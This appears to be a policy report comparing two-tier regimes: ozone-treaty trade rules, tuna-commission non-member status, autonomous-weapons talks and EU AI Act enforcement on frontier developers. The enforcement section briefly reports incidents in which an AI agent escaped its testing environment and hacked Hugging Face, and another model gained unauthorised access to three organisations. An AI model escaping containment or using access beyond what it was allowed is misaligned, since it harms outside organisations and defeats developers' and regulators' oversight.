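Membership grew quickly. The Climate Leadership Council, an American advocacy group, reports in *An International Climate Success Story* that 46 countries ratified at first, including all the major producers. The OECD counted 163 members in 1997, and every state had joined by 2009.

Victor writes that the threat of trade restrictions "helps explain why so many countries have joined". The OECD agrees, but says that nobody can separate the threat's effect from that of the other reasons to join, which included aid, the ten-year delay and public alarm about the ozone layer. Few developing countries besides Mexico joined before mid-1990, although the import ban was already in force. In June 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer members' extra costs, and membership rose rapidly afterwards.

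South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is the best evidence that the trade threat worked. It was making more of its own CFCs each year and could probably have become self-sufficient. Its expected costs of adapting were also much higher than the money it could expect from the fund, so aid alone is a poor explanation for why it joined. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe.

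Members could not have carried out much of the threat. CFC solvents leave no detectable trace in finished electronics, and in 1993, a year after South Korea joined, members dropped the idea of banning electronics made with them because the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit.

India and China's decisions to join are better evidence for the effect of financial help than for the effect of trade restrictions. Both made it clear that they would join only if they received enough money, and members set aside an extra $80 million for their accession. Together they had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, so their large home markets may have made them less worried about losing access to others. Each new member raised the penalty for staying out by leaving outsiders with fewer trading partners, and few were left once India and China had joined.

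Some economists doubt that the trade rules mattered even then. *Why cooperate?*, a 2003 paper by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, disputes that the rules made the protocol more attractive to join, according to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental treaties. The evidence from South Korea conflicts with that from India and China, so the threat probably mattered most to countries that depended on exports.

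A penalty for outsiders no longer applies to anyone once every state has joined, and it did little to stop members from cheating. In the 1990s, American customs officers found importers passing off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were exempt from the limits. In a presentation on the treaty, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite a recent rise in CFC-11 emissions from China, long after China should have stopped using CFCs.

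Trade terms can still influence members if they are part of other agreements. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* finds that countries that signed regional trade agreements later used more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their targets. Agreements that included clauses on those chemicals offset the increase.

### Cooperating non-members in the tuna fisheries

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has a problem much like the ozone treaty's. It limits how much tuna and swordfish its members may catch, but ships from non-members can take the fish that members leave. Many shipowners register in a country they have no real tie to because its government asks little of them, an arrangement called a flag of convenience.

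In the 1990s ICCAT turned to import bans on tuna from such countries. The study of 647 treaties, drawing on work by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, reports that shipowners who lost their customers pressed their governments to join. Five of those governments tightened their control of fishing and joined ICCAT: Panama, Honduras, Belize, Sierra Leone, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. These cases are all successes, so they don't show how often such bans work. The bans put more pressure on flag states than the ozone rules put on India, because a flag state usually has few buyers for tuna at home.

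A ship can also easily escape an import ban on a country. If Honduran tuna loses its market, the owner can register the ship elsewhere and sell the same catch under a new flag, while Honduras reforms a register that the worst ships have left. Tuna commissions responded by tracking individual ships. The southern bluefin tuna commission (CCSBT) reported that by 2003 ICCAT had a "white list" of authorised vessels and had begun a black list of those fishing illegally. The shift suggests that changing flags was a serious problem, though it doesn't show how many ships did it.

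ICCAT also offers outsiders a recognised position short of membership, that of cooperating non-member. The current rules, in ICCAT (2021), instruct its secretariat to write every year to each non-member known to be fishing in its waters, urging it to join or to apply for this status. An applicant must take several steps:

- apply at least 90 days before the annual meeting;
- send its past catch figures, where it has them, details of its current fleet, and all the data that members must report;
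- commit itself to respect ICCAT's conservation rules and explain how it makes its ships obey them;
- confirm that it intends to pay at least half of what it would owe as a member.

A compliance committee reviews the application and the applicant's record in other fisheries bodies, then makes a recommendation to the full commission. The committee must be careful not to let in surplus ships from other oceans. The status comes up for review every year, and the commission can revoke it if the state breaks the rules.

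Cooperating non-members mainly gain the right to catch fish. In one catch schedule for 2010 to 2013, members and cooperating non-members both had quotas, which would be cut if the total catch exceeded the limit. Cooperating status should also protect a state's exporters, because it marks the state as one that is not undermining the limits. The status is open to "fishing entities", a term that in practice means Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties as a state. Armed groups cannot join treaties either, and Geneva Call's pledge gave them a way to commit themselves.

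ICCAT recently began asking cooperating non-members to pay half the dues because they could hold quotas without paying for the body that protected the stock, which gave them a good reason never to join. Japan argued in a 2021 proposal that these states received fishing opportunities and should share the costs. The payments are still voluntary, but since 2024 a state that does not pay has had to explain why, and the commission may consider its record when it decides on conservation rules.

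The IATTC, which manages tuna in the eastern Pacific, applied the same idea without an entry test. According to its *Measures for deterring non-Parties*, its register of authorised ships included those of non-members whether or not they were cooperating, perhaps because it had no criteria for deciding who was. Being listed therefore gave an uncooperative government no reason to change.

### The study of 647 treaties

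South Korea and Belize are single cases, but *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* tests the idea on treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. It counts 28 kinds of clause that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it, then compares these counts with how many states joined after each treaty took effect and how often members amended it. The comparison adjusts for each treaty's age and word count, a rough measure of how demanding the treaty is.

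Each additional kind of trade restriction in a treaty goes with about 15 percent more accessions (95 percent range: 5 to 26 percent) and about 23 percent more amendments. A treaty of average age and length with no trade clauses gained six or seven members after it took effect, so one more restriction goes with roughly one more member. Clauses that encourage trade show no such link. The study suggests that governments may react more strongly to the prospect of losing trade than of gaining it.

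Amendments usually make a treaty stricter. In a random sample of 183 amendments, about 90 percent clearly or probably improved environmental governance and about 2 percent weakened protection. This suggests that a treaty with a lower tier may not stay weak, although the link appears only in treaties with an amendment procedure.

The result for accessions is less robust than the one for amendments. When the study controls for the number of states a treaty started with, the coefficient on its index of restrictions falls from 2.53 to 1.04 (standard error 0.60) and no longer clearly differs from zero.

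A bigger problem is that the measure of restriction includes quarantine rules, labelling and limits on extracting natural resources, which 618 of the treaties contain. Only 23 treaties regulate imports from non-members and 32 regulate exports to them. The index gives those clauses extra weight, but most of the variation must come from rules that do not single out outsiders. The study is therefore good evidence that treaties with more trade restrictions keep growing, but weak evidence that punishing non-members is the cause. Negotiators may also put trade rules into treaties on widely traded goods, and many countries have reason to join those treaties anyway.

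### A lower tier with a reward and a tier without one

Amended Protocol II, the weaker landmine agreement, has none of the features that gave these lower tiers their force.

| Lower tier | Entry test | Benefit | How a state loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | None beyond ratifying | Respectability | Only by choosing to leave |
| Ozone exemption | Data showing full compliance | Trade with members in the chemicals | It lapses unless members renew it |
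| Ozone delayed schedule | Developing country with low use per person | Ten more years, and aid | Using too much, or failing to report baseline data |
| Cooperating non-member in ICCAT | Data, a pledge and an offer to pay | A share of the catch | The commission revokes it |

A fishing state that ignores the limits can lose its quota at the next annual review. India, by contrast, would have remained in the protocol even if it had left its minefields unfenced in 2002, and could still have cited the protocol as a reason for refusing the ban.

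The entry tests also make downgrading less harmful. An exempted outsider had to meet the ozone treaty's full limits, so a state that chose exemption over membership would have done almost no extra harm to the ozone layer. The slower schedule was much weaker, but the United States, which was neither a developing country nor a low user, could not switch to it.

This design needs something that outsiders want and members control, such as customers for tuna or, in proposals for AI, advanced chips. Members of a landmine ban have little leverage of this kind. India and Pakistan wanted the mines for their own border and had already stopped exporting them.

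### Fairness, coercion and trade law

Developing countries objected from the start that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and were asking others to limit their growth to repair it. Members responded with the delay and the fund, which they set at about $1.3 billion in total for 1991 to 1999. The fisheries rules are harder to defend as fair. ICCAT's black list at first covered only ships from non-members, and the commission put off until 2003 the decision on whether to include members' ships. Non-members could fairly object that a member's ship could make the same illegal catch without being listed.

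A government that joins a treaty because it will otherwise lose its export markets has not consented very freely. Defenders of the ozone treaty can answer that it let outsiders keep trading if they met its limits, so it penalized their conduct rather than their refusal to join. That answer is only partly convincing, because outsiders had no vote on the limits, and by 2012 some states also had to promise to ratify.

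Russia, a party to the treaty, told the other members in 1995 that it could not meet the deadlines, and they restricted its exports of the chemicals. According to Victor, Russia argued that they should have tried milder measures first, such as financial help or a formal caution. The members did combine the restriction with support from an international environmental fund, which released money only if the compliance committee approved Russia's plan.

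The remaining objection is that these bans may conflict with trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to treat the same product differently depending on which member it comes from, and a ban on CFCs from countries outside the Montreal Protocol can do this. Victor judged in 1996 that it was unclear whether such sanctions were compatible with those rules, though the question did not arise in trade with countries outside the WTO. The usual defence is Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and conserving natural resources, provided they are not a pretext for arbitrary discrimination.

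The ozone exemption strengthens that defence because it treats non-members according to what they do. A total ban would be harder to justify. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* suggests that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider prohibiting all imports of the plastics it covers from non-members. If they adopt such a ban without an exemption like the ozone treaty's, a country that had cleaned up its plastics industry but not ratified the treaty could reasonably call the ban discriminatory.

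## Autonomous weapons: ban talks and voluntary declarations

Countries that imported tuna or exported CFCs could make it expensive for others to refuse a treaty. Governments that want to ban autonomous weapons lack similar leverage over the states that build them, and no ban exists yet. The only international rules written specifically for military AI are voluntary, so the fallback rules exist without a strict treaty.

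An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. For example, the operator of an explosive drone might load a target profile before launch, such as the radio signal of an air-defence radar or the outline of a tank, and set an area and a time limit. The drone then circles over the battlefield and dives when its software finds a close enough match between the sensor readings and the profile. The operator has chosen a type of target and an area, but not the particular object or the moment. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users will therefore probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. If a pilot instead watches a video feed and decides when the drone dives, it is a remote-controlled weapon.

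### Two tiers inside one treaty

Many governments that want new law favour a "two-tier approach", which the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) described as a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons and limits on all the others. Governments disagree about which weapons are unacceptable. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban systems that target people and restrict the rest.

The circling drone shows how this differs from a ban with a separate fallback. Suppose its operator can set it to hunt either people or radars. The middle column below follows the ICRC's division, and the right-hand column assumes a complete ban alongside a separate, weaker agreement, as there is for mines.

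| State and drone setting | One treaty with two tiers | Complete ban beside a separate fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the treaty, hunting people | Illegal | Illegal |
| Member of the treaty, hunting radars | Legal within limits on area, time and supervision | Illegal |
| Holdout, either setting | No new rule | Legal under the fallback's conditions, if the state has accepted them |

Under the two-tier approach, the type of weapon determines whether it is prohibited or only limited, so a member can't choose the looser rule for itself. A country whose army needs radar-hunting drones can still join. But a government that rejects the prohibitions also escapes the limits, because both are in the same treaty. A separate fallback rule could still apply to that government.

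A member could also try to describe a weapon as milder than it is. If only a software setting separates the banned drone from the legal one, an inspector who sees the drone in a depot learns very little, and its wreckage may not show which setting the operator used. In the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's contrast between tankers' ballast tanks and their oil discharges, a software setting is much closer to the discharges.

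### The talks before November 2026

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The United States, Japan and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules at the 2021 review conference, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Two years later, members gave a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend, the narrower task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed the UN General Assembly's parallel consultations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

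The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions are not binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India were among the four, and China abstained. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

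Support for negotiating grew in the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken that position, 66 of them CCW members (Stop Killer Robots 2026). Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 members, which would be enough in the General Assembly but not in the CCW, which works by consensus.

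The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, with an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. On a plain reading, this description excludes a system that could only destroy unoccupied equipment.

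EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines how much the new wording covers. The experts' draft of the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination, which limited the definition to parts the weapon needs in order to work. This excluded a military weather station, for example, because a missile battery can fire without its data. The chair said that the new phrase means the same thing. But in a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer may confirm it and whichever launcher is nearest may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. The new wording could cover all of these parts because they are *capable* of contributing. Governments might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon, and it isn't clear that they intended this.

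The same report lost several safeguards in its last hours. The deletions included a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, a reference to ethical considerations, and human review, before a strike, of targets identified by AI. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed for the cuts. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) says the final round of editing lasted 15 hours. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), which covers the Post's article for China's state news agency, adds that the two governments each brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

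The ICRC had praised the draft in its working paper for the August session for preserving carefully crafted wording. The deleted safeguards are the kind that would apply to weapons the treaty permits, so the cuts especially weakened the regulated tier. A ban on a few extreme systems would restrict armies very little if the rules for all other systems required almost nothing.

The provisions that the United States cut from the international text were similar to ones its own forces already had to follow under a 2023 Pentagon directive. In June 2026, however, President Trump ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days, and the Pentagon had not published the new version by late September. If the government expected to loosen its own rules, it had good reason to keep the old ones out of an international document.

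### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the conference's text changed. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is largely independent of that view.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft included a proposal for a "framework protocol", which is odd because the convention is already a framework with five protocols.

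The supporters then made concessions through the night. They gave up the promise of a protocol, first accepting an instrument with the "presumption of a protocol" and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still called for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and that phrase. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase had been deleted, which removed the two-tier approach from the mandate.

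The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument by consensus, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The presiding Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives a more accurate description. A mandate to write an instrument is more than the CCW had managed in over a decade of talks, but any member can veto the instrument in 2028.

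The main powers refuse for different reasons. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and its delegates reportedly said that they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. India has long called a binding treaty premature. China has said that it supports a ban, but in 2022 it defined unacceptable systems as those that are lethal, run without any human control for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and evolve on their own. A system would have to meet all five criteria, so the ban would cover almost nothing, because an army has no use for a weapon that nobody can stop.

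Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the highest count of supporters. Jurist describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so fewer are probably prepared to sign a strict treaty.

Pakistan wants a treaty too, and told the conference that the CCW's credibility depended on what the conference decided. It has refused to join the bans on mines and cluster munitions, weapons it regards as useful for its defence. Its support for a ban on autonomous weapons suggests that governments judge a ban partly by whether they or their rivals would lose more.

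### What the voluntary texts ask

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a final text that November. It covers military AI in general, including planning and logistics as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their working lives and train personnel not to trust a machine's output too readily. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons and provides for no inspections. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

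The United States unveiled the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands held in The Hague with South Korea. That summit also produced a vaguer "call to action". A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, issued a Blueprint for Action that restored the principle of human control over nuclear decisions. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to raise awareness and advance practical measures, according to SEPOS, the Swiss government's security policy office. The summit's text affirms human responsibility for AI weapons and asks governments to share information about their oversight, where national security permits.

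| State | Position on a treaty, 2026 | Political Declaration, 2023 | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | Launched it | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Supports a very narrow ban | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Says existing law is enough | Did not endorse | Not invited | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
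| India | Calls a treaty premature | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Apparently did not endorse |
| All endorsers | | Nearly 60 | About 60 | About 60 | 35 |

Support therefore held steady until 2024 and then fell by roughly two-fifths. At A Coruña, 85 countries attended and 35 endorsed the text. The number of these four powers that accepted the summit texts fell from two to one to none, which matters more for a fallback. Some delegates at A Coruña said strained relations between Washington and its allies had made governments wary of signing without knowing where the Americans stood. If that is right, part of the fall had little to do with autonomous weapons, and later endorsements could reverse some of it.

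A few states that resist a treaty have accepted a voluntary text. Israel declined to endorse the call to action in The Hague but later endorsed the American declaration. Russia and India accepted none of the voluntary texts, although on mines both belong to Amended Protocol II, which is binding. Making a rule voluntary does not seem to make it automatically more acceptable. Russia can already fall back on the existing law of war, which requires nothing new of it. India would have given up almost nothing by endorsing any of these texts, so its refusal probably had more to do with not wanting to start moving towards binding limits.

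### Effects on weapons and doctrine

So far, no purchasing decision, change of doctrine or restraint in battle can be traced to the declarations. No government appears to have publicly cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of them.

The American case shows why such an effect would be hard to find. The declaration invited other governments to adopt practices the United States already had. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for military AI in 2020 and issued its revised directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before the State Department unveiled the declaration. The self-destruct rule for scattered mines is similar in this respect, but it is treaty law. The declaration creates no legal obstacle to loosening the Pentagon directive, which is now under revision.

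The declaration could have had more effect on smaller armies that lacked procedures for testing AI or training its users. But such changes would be internal and mostly secret, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a new training course came from the declaration, NATO's own principles or the army's own judgment. Parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons for legality.

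Meanwhile, military use of AI has grown. InternetUA's summary of the Washington Post investigation reports that American forces used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. It also says that Israel used AI extensively in Gaza. Neither example proves that anybody broke the declarations, since software that suggests targets to a human officer is not an autonomous weapon, and the declarations permit autonomous weapons anyway. But one officer reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each, and ten officers sharing the work would have only about 14 minutes. The clause that disappeared from the experts' report in September concerned this kind of review.

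### Do soft commitments prepare the way for a treaty?

Those who think voluntary rules help a treaty can point to a 2023 statement in which the International Committee of the Red Cross cited the summit in The Hague as evidence of an appetite for political action and urged governments to begin treaty negotiations. A summit lets defence ministries get used to discussing limits, and some of its language can later move into law. Many governments, including Austria and New Zealand, have endorsed the American declaration and still want a binding treaty. The number of states ready to negotiate rose from 42 to more than 70 in the year before the last expert session, when the voluntary texts were already well established. This is evidence against the idea that these texts satisfied governments that would otherwise have pressed for a ban.

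It doesn't show that the voluntary texts caused the rise either, because campaigners had been lobbying throughout and the war in Ukraine had made armed drones familiar.

The opposing view is that a voluntary declaration gives a government a respectable alternative to a treaty. The United States did argue for voluntary norms over a treaty in November 2026, but nine months earlier it had declined to endorse the newest set. So it used the idea of a fallback to oppose the treaty without accepting the fallback itself. This is worse than India's use of the mine protocol, because India at least accepted legal duties on marking and detectability.

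Several facts nevertheless count against the claim that the declarations displaced a treaty. The United States helped to block binding rules in 2021, more than a year before its declaration existed, so the declaration cannot have caused the original refusal. The United States also voted against the General Assembly resolution in late 2025 and stayed out of the voluntary A Coruña text three months later. If it had been substituting declarations for a treaty, it should have moved closer to the voluntary texts as it moved away from a treaty. A change of administration explains both moves better. Russia, which did most to weaken the November mandate, never had a declaration it could use to justify refusing a treaty.

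The declarations thus seem to have made little difference in either direction. The CCW instrument itself poses a more serious risk of displacing a strict treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere, as governments did with mines and cluster munitions after consensus had produced weak rules or none. The General Assembly could start such talks by majority vote. If it did, a strict treaty might exist by the time the CCW experts finish, and their text would then be a fallback to that treaty, open to Russia and the United States.

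Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same decision that fifty governments faced over cluster munitions in 2011, whether to accept a weaker fallback, but violations would be harder to prove. A cluster bomb leaves submunitions on the ground that investigators can photograph and identify, so a government accused of using one has to respond to physical evidence. An army accused of letting a drone choose its own target can say that an officer approved the strike, and outsiders will seldom be able to prove otherwise. Stigma works poorly when nobody can prove a violation, so the ban would probably have less effect on those who refuse to join than the bans on mines and cluster munitions have had. That strengthens the case for accepting a fallback, provided that it contains something outsiders can check. A duty to record who approved each strike and to open the records to investigators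 afterwards would meet that condition, but a promise to use AI responsibly would not.

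## Frontier AI companies: codes some sign and laws that bind the rest

A government loses very little by rejecting rules on autonomous weapons. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more at stake because they want to sell in places whose laws apply to them whether they agree or not. The European Union's AI Act binds every such company that sells there. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers signed in the summer of 2025 and Meta refused to sign. AI companies therefore already operate under a small two-tier regime, in which those that refuse the code are still bound by the lower tier, the Act.

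### What the signatories promised

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the code of practice three weeks before the duties began. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty.

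The transparency chapter commits a company to fill in a standard form describing each model, and the copyright chapter commits it to adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk.

The safety chapter is the part of the code closest to a strict treaty. Each signatory writes a framework that states which severe risks it will look for, how it will measure them and how much risk it will accept. It tests each model, usually with outside evaluators, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria. It then reports on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and must report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code bans no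 model, so a company with lax criteria could follow every step and still release a dangerous one.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others on the list are small firms with no frontier models, so the safety chapter places no burden on them, much as the mine ban placed little burden on states without mines. No major Chinese developer has signed.

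### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, urged the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act, according to TipRanks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more favourable and told Reuters that the company welcomed direct contact with the AI Office (interview carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

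xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its statement supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions overreach. xAI thus accepted the chapter for the most powerful models and refused the two that apply to everybody. Copyright was probably the expensive part, since developers train models largely on other people's work, while a company writes most of its own safety criteria.

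### What the Act requires of a company that refuses

A company that does not follow the code must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

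The code covers largely the same subjects, so a company that refuses to sign mainly takes on a heavier burden of proof. OpenAI, which signed, can point to the code, while Meta, which refused, has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The ozone treaty similarly let countries that had not joined keep trading if their data showed that they met the members' limits.

The EU warned that companies that refuse to sign the code may also get more attention from regulators, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,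 according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Act has lighter rules for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a free licence. But those lighter rules don't cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta therefore can't reduce its duties for a frontier model by giving the model away.

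### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a second request risks a fine.

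Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not say who had received the safety questions, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

The names of two recipients became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

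Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not protect them once something went wrong. No publicly known safety case concerns a company that refused, but this is weak evidence that the refusers behave better, because the AI Office can only investigate what it hears about. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If a model from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek had done the same, people outside the company might not know.

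Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before the company has put it on the market. The code's safety chapter applies throughout a model's development, including before release. If the Act does not cover that period, the code is stricter, and its signatories have promised something that the law does not require of Meta, which refused to sign.

The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone yet. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

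### The Seoul commitments and three state laws

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the oldest of these rules and the weakest in law. A company that breaks them faces no penalty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set limits beyond which it would consider risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those limits. The signatories included Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

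Some American states have since made parts of these promises compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's audit rule.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks pass its limits | May 2024 |
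| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Framework, outside testing, reports on models and incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
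| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows the same for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times higher, since 3 percent of revenue is about $15 million for the smallest company that New York covers. State laws may matter more through lawsuits than through fines. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (November 2026).

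SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. The Illinois audits could also encourage companies to promise less, since an auditor can more easily confirm that a company kept a vague promise than a precise one.

### How signers and refusers compare

The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter AI regulation. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The December 2025 grades below come from the same index, and the July 2025 grades come from a summary on Stocktwits.

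| Company | Seoul | EU code | Published framework, 2026 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | C- | C | C |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | Not graded | Not graded | F |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Yes | D | D | F |
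| Meta | Signed | Refused | Yes | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | Not signed | No | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not signed | No | Not graded | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | No | F | D | F |

The four full signatories average 1.82 on the numerical scores behind the 2026 grades, while the four companies that signed no part of the code average 0.89. A C is 2.0 on this scale and a D is 1.0. The gap comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mistral, the other full signatory, scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine companies.

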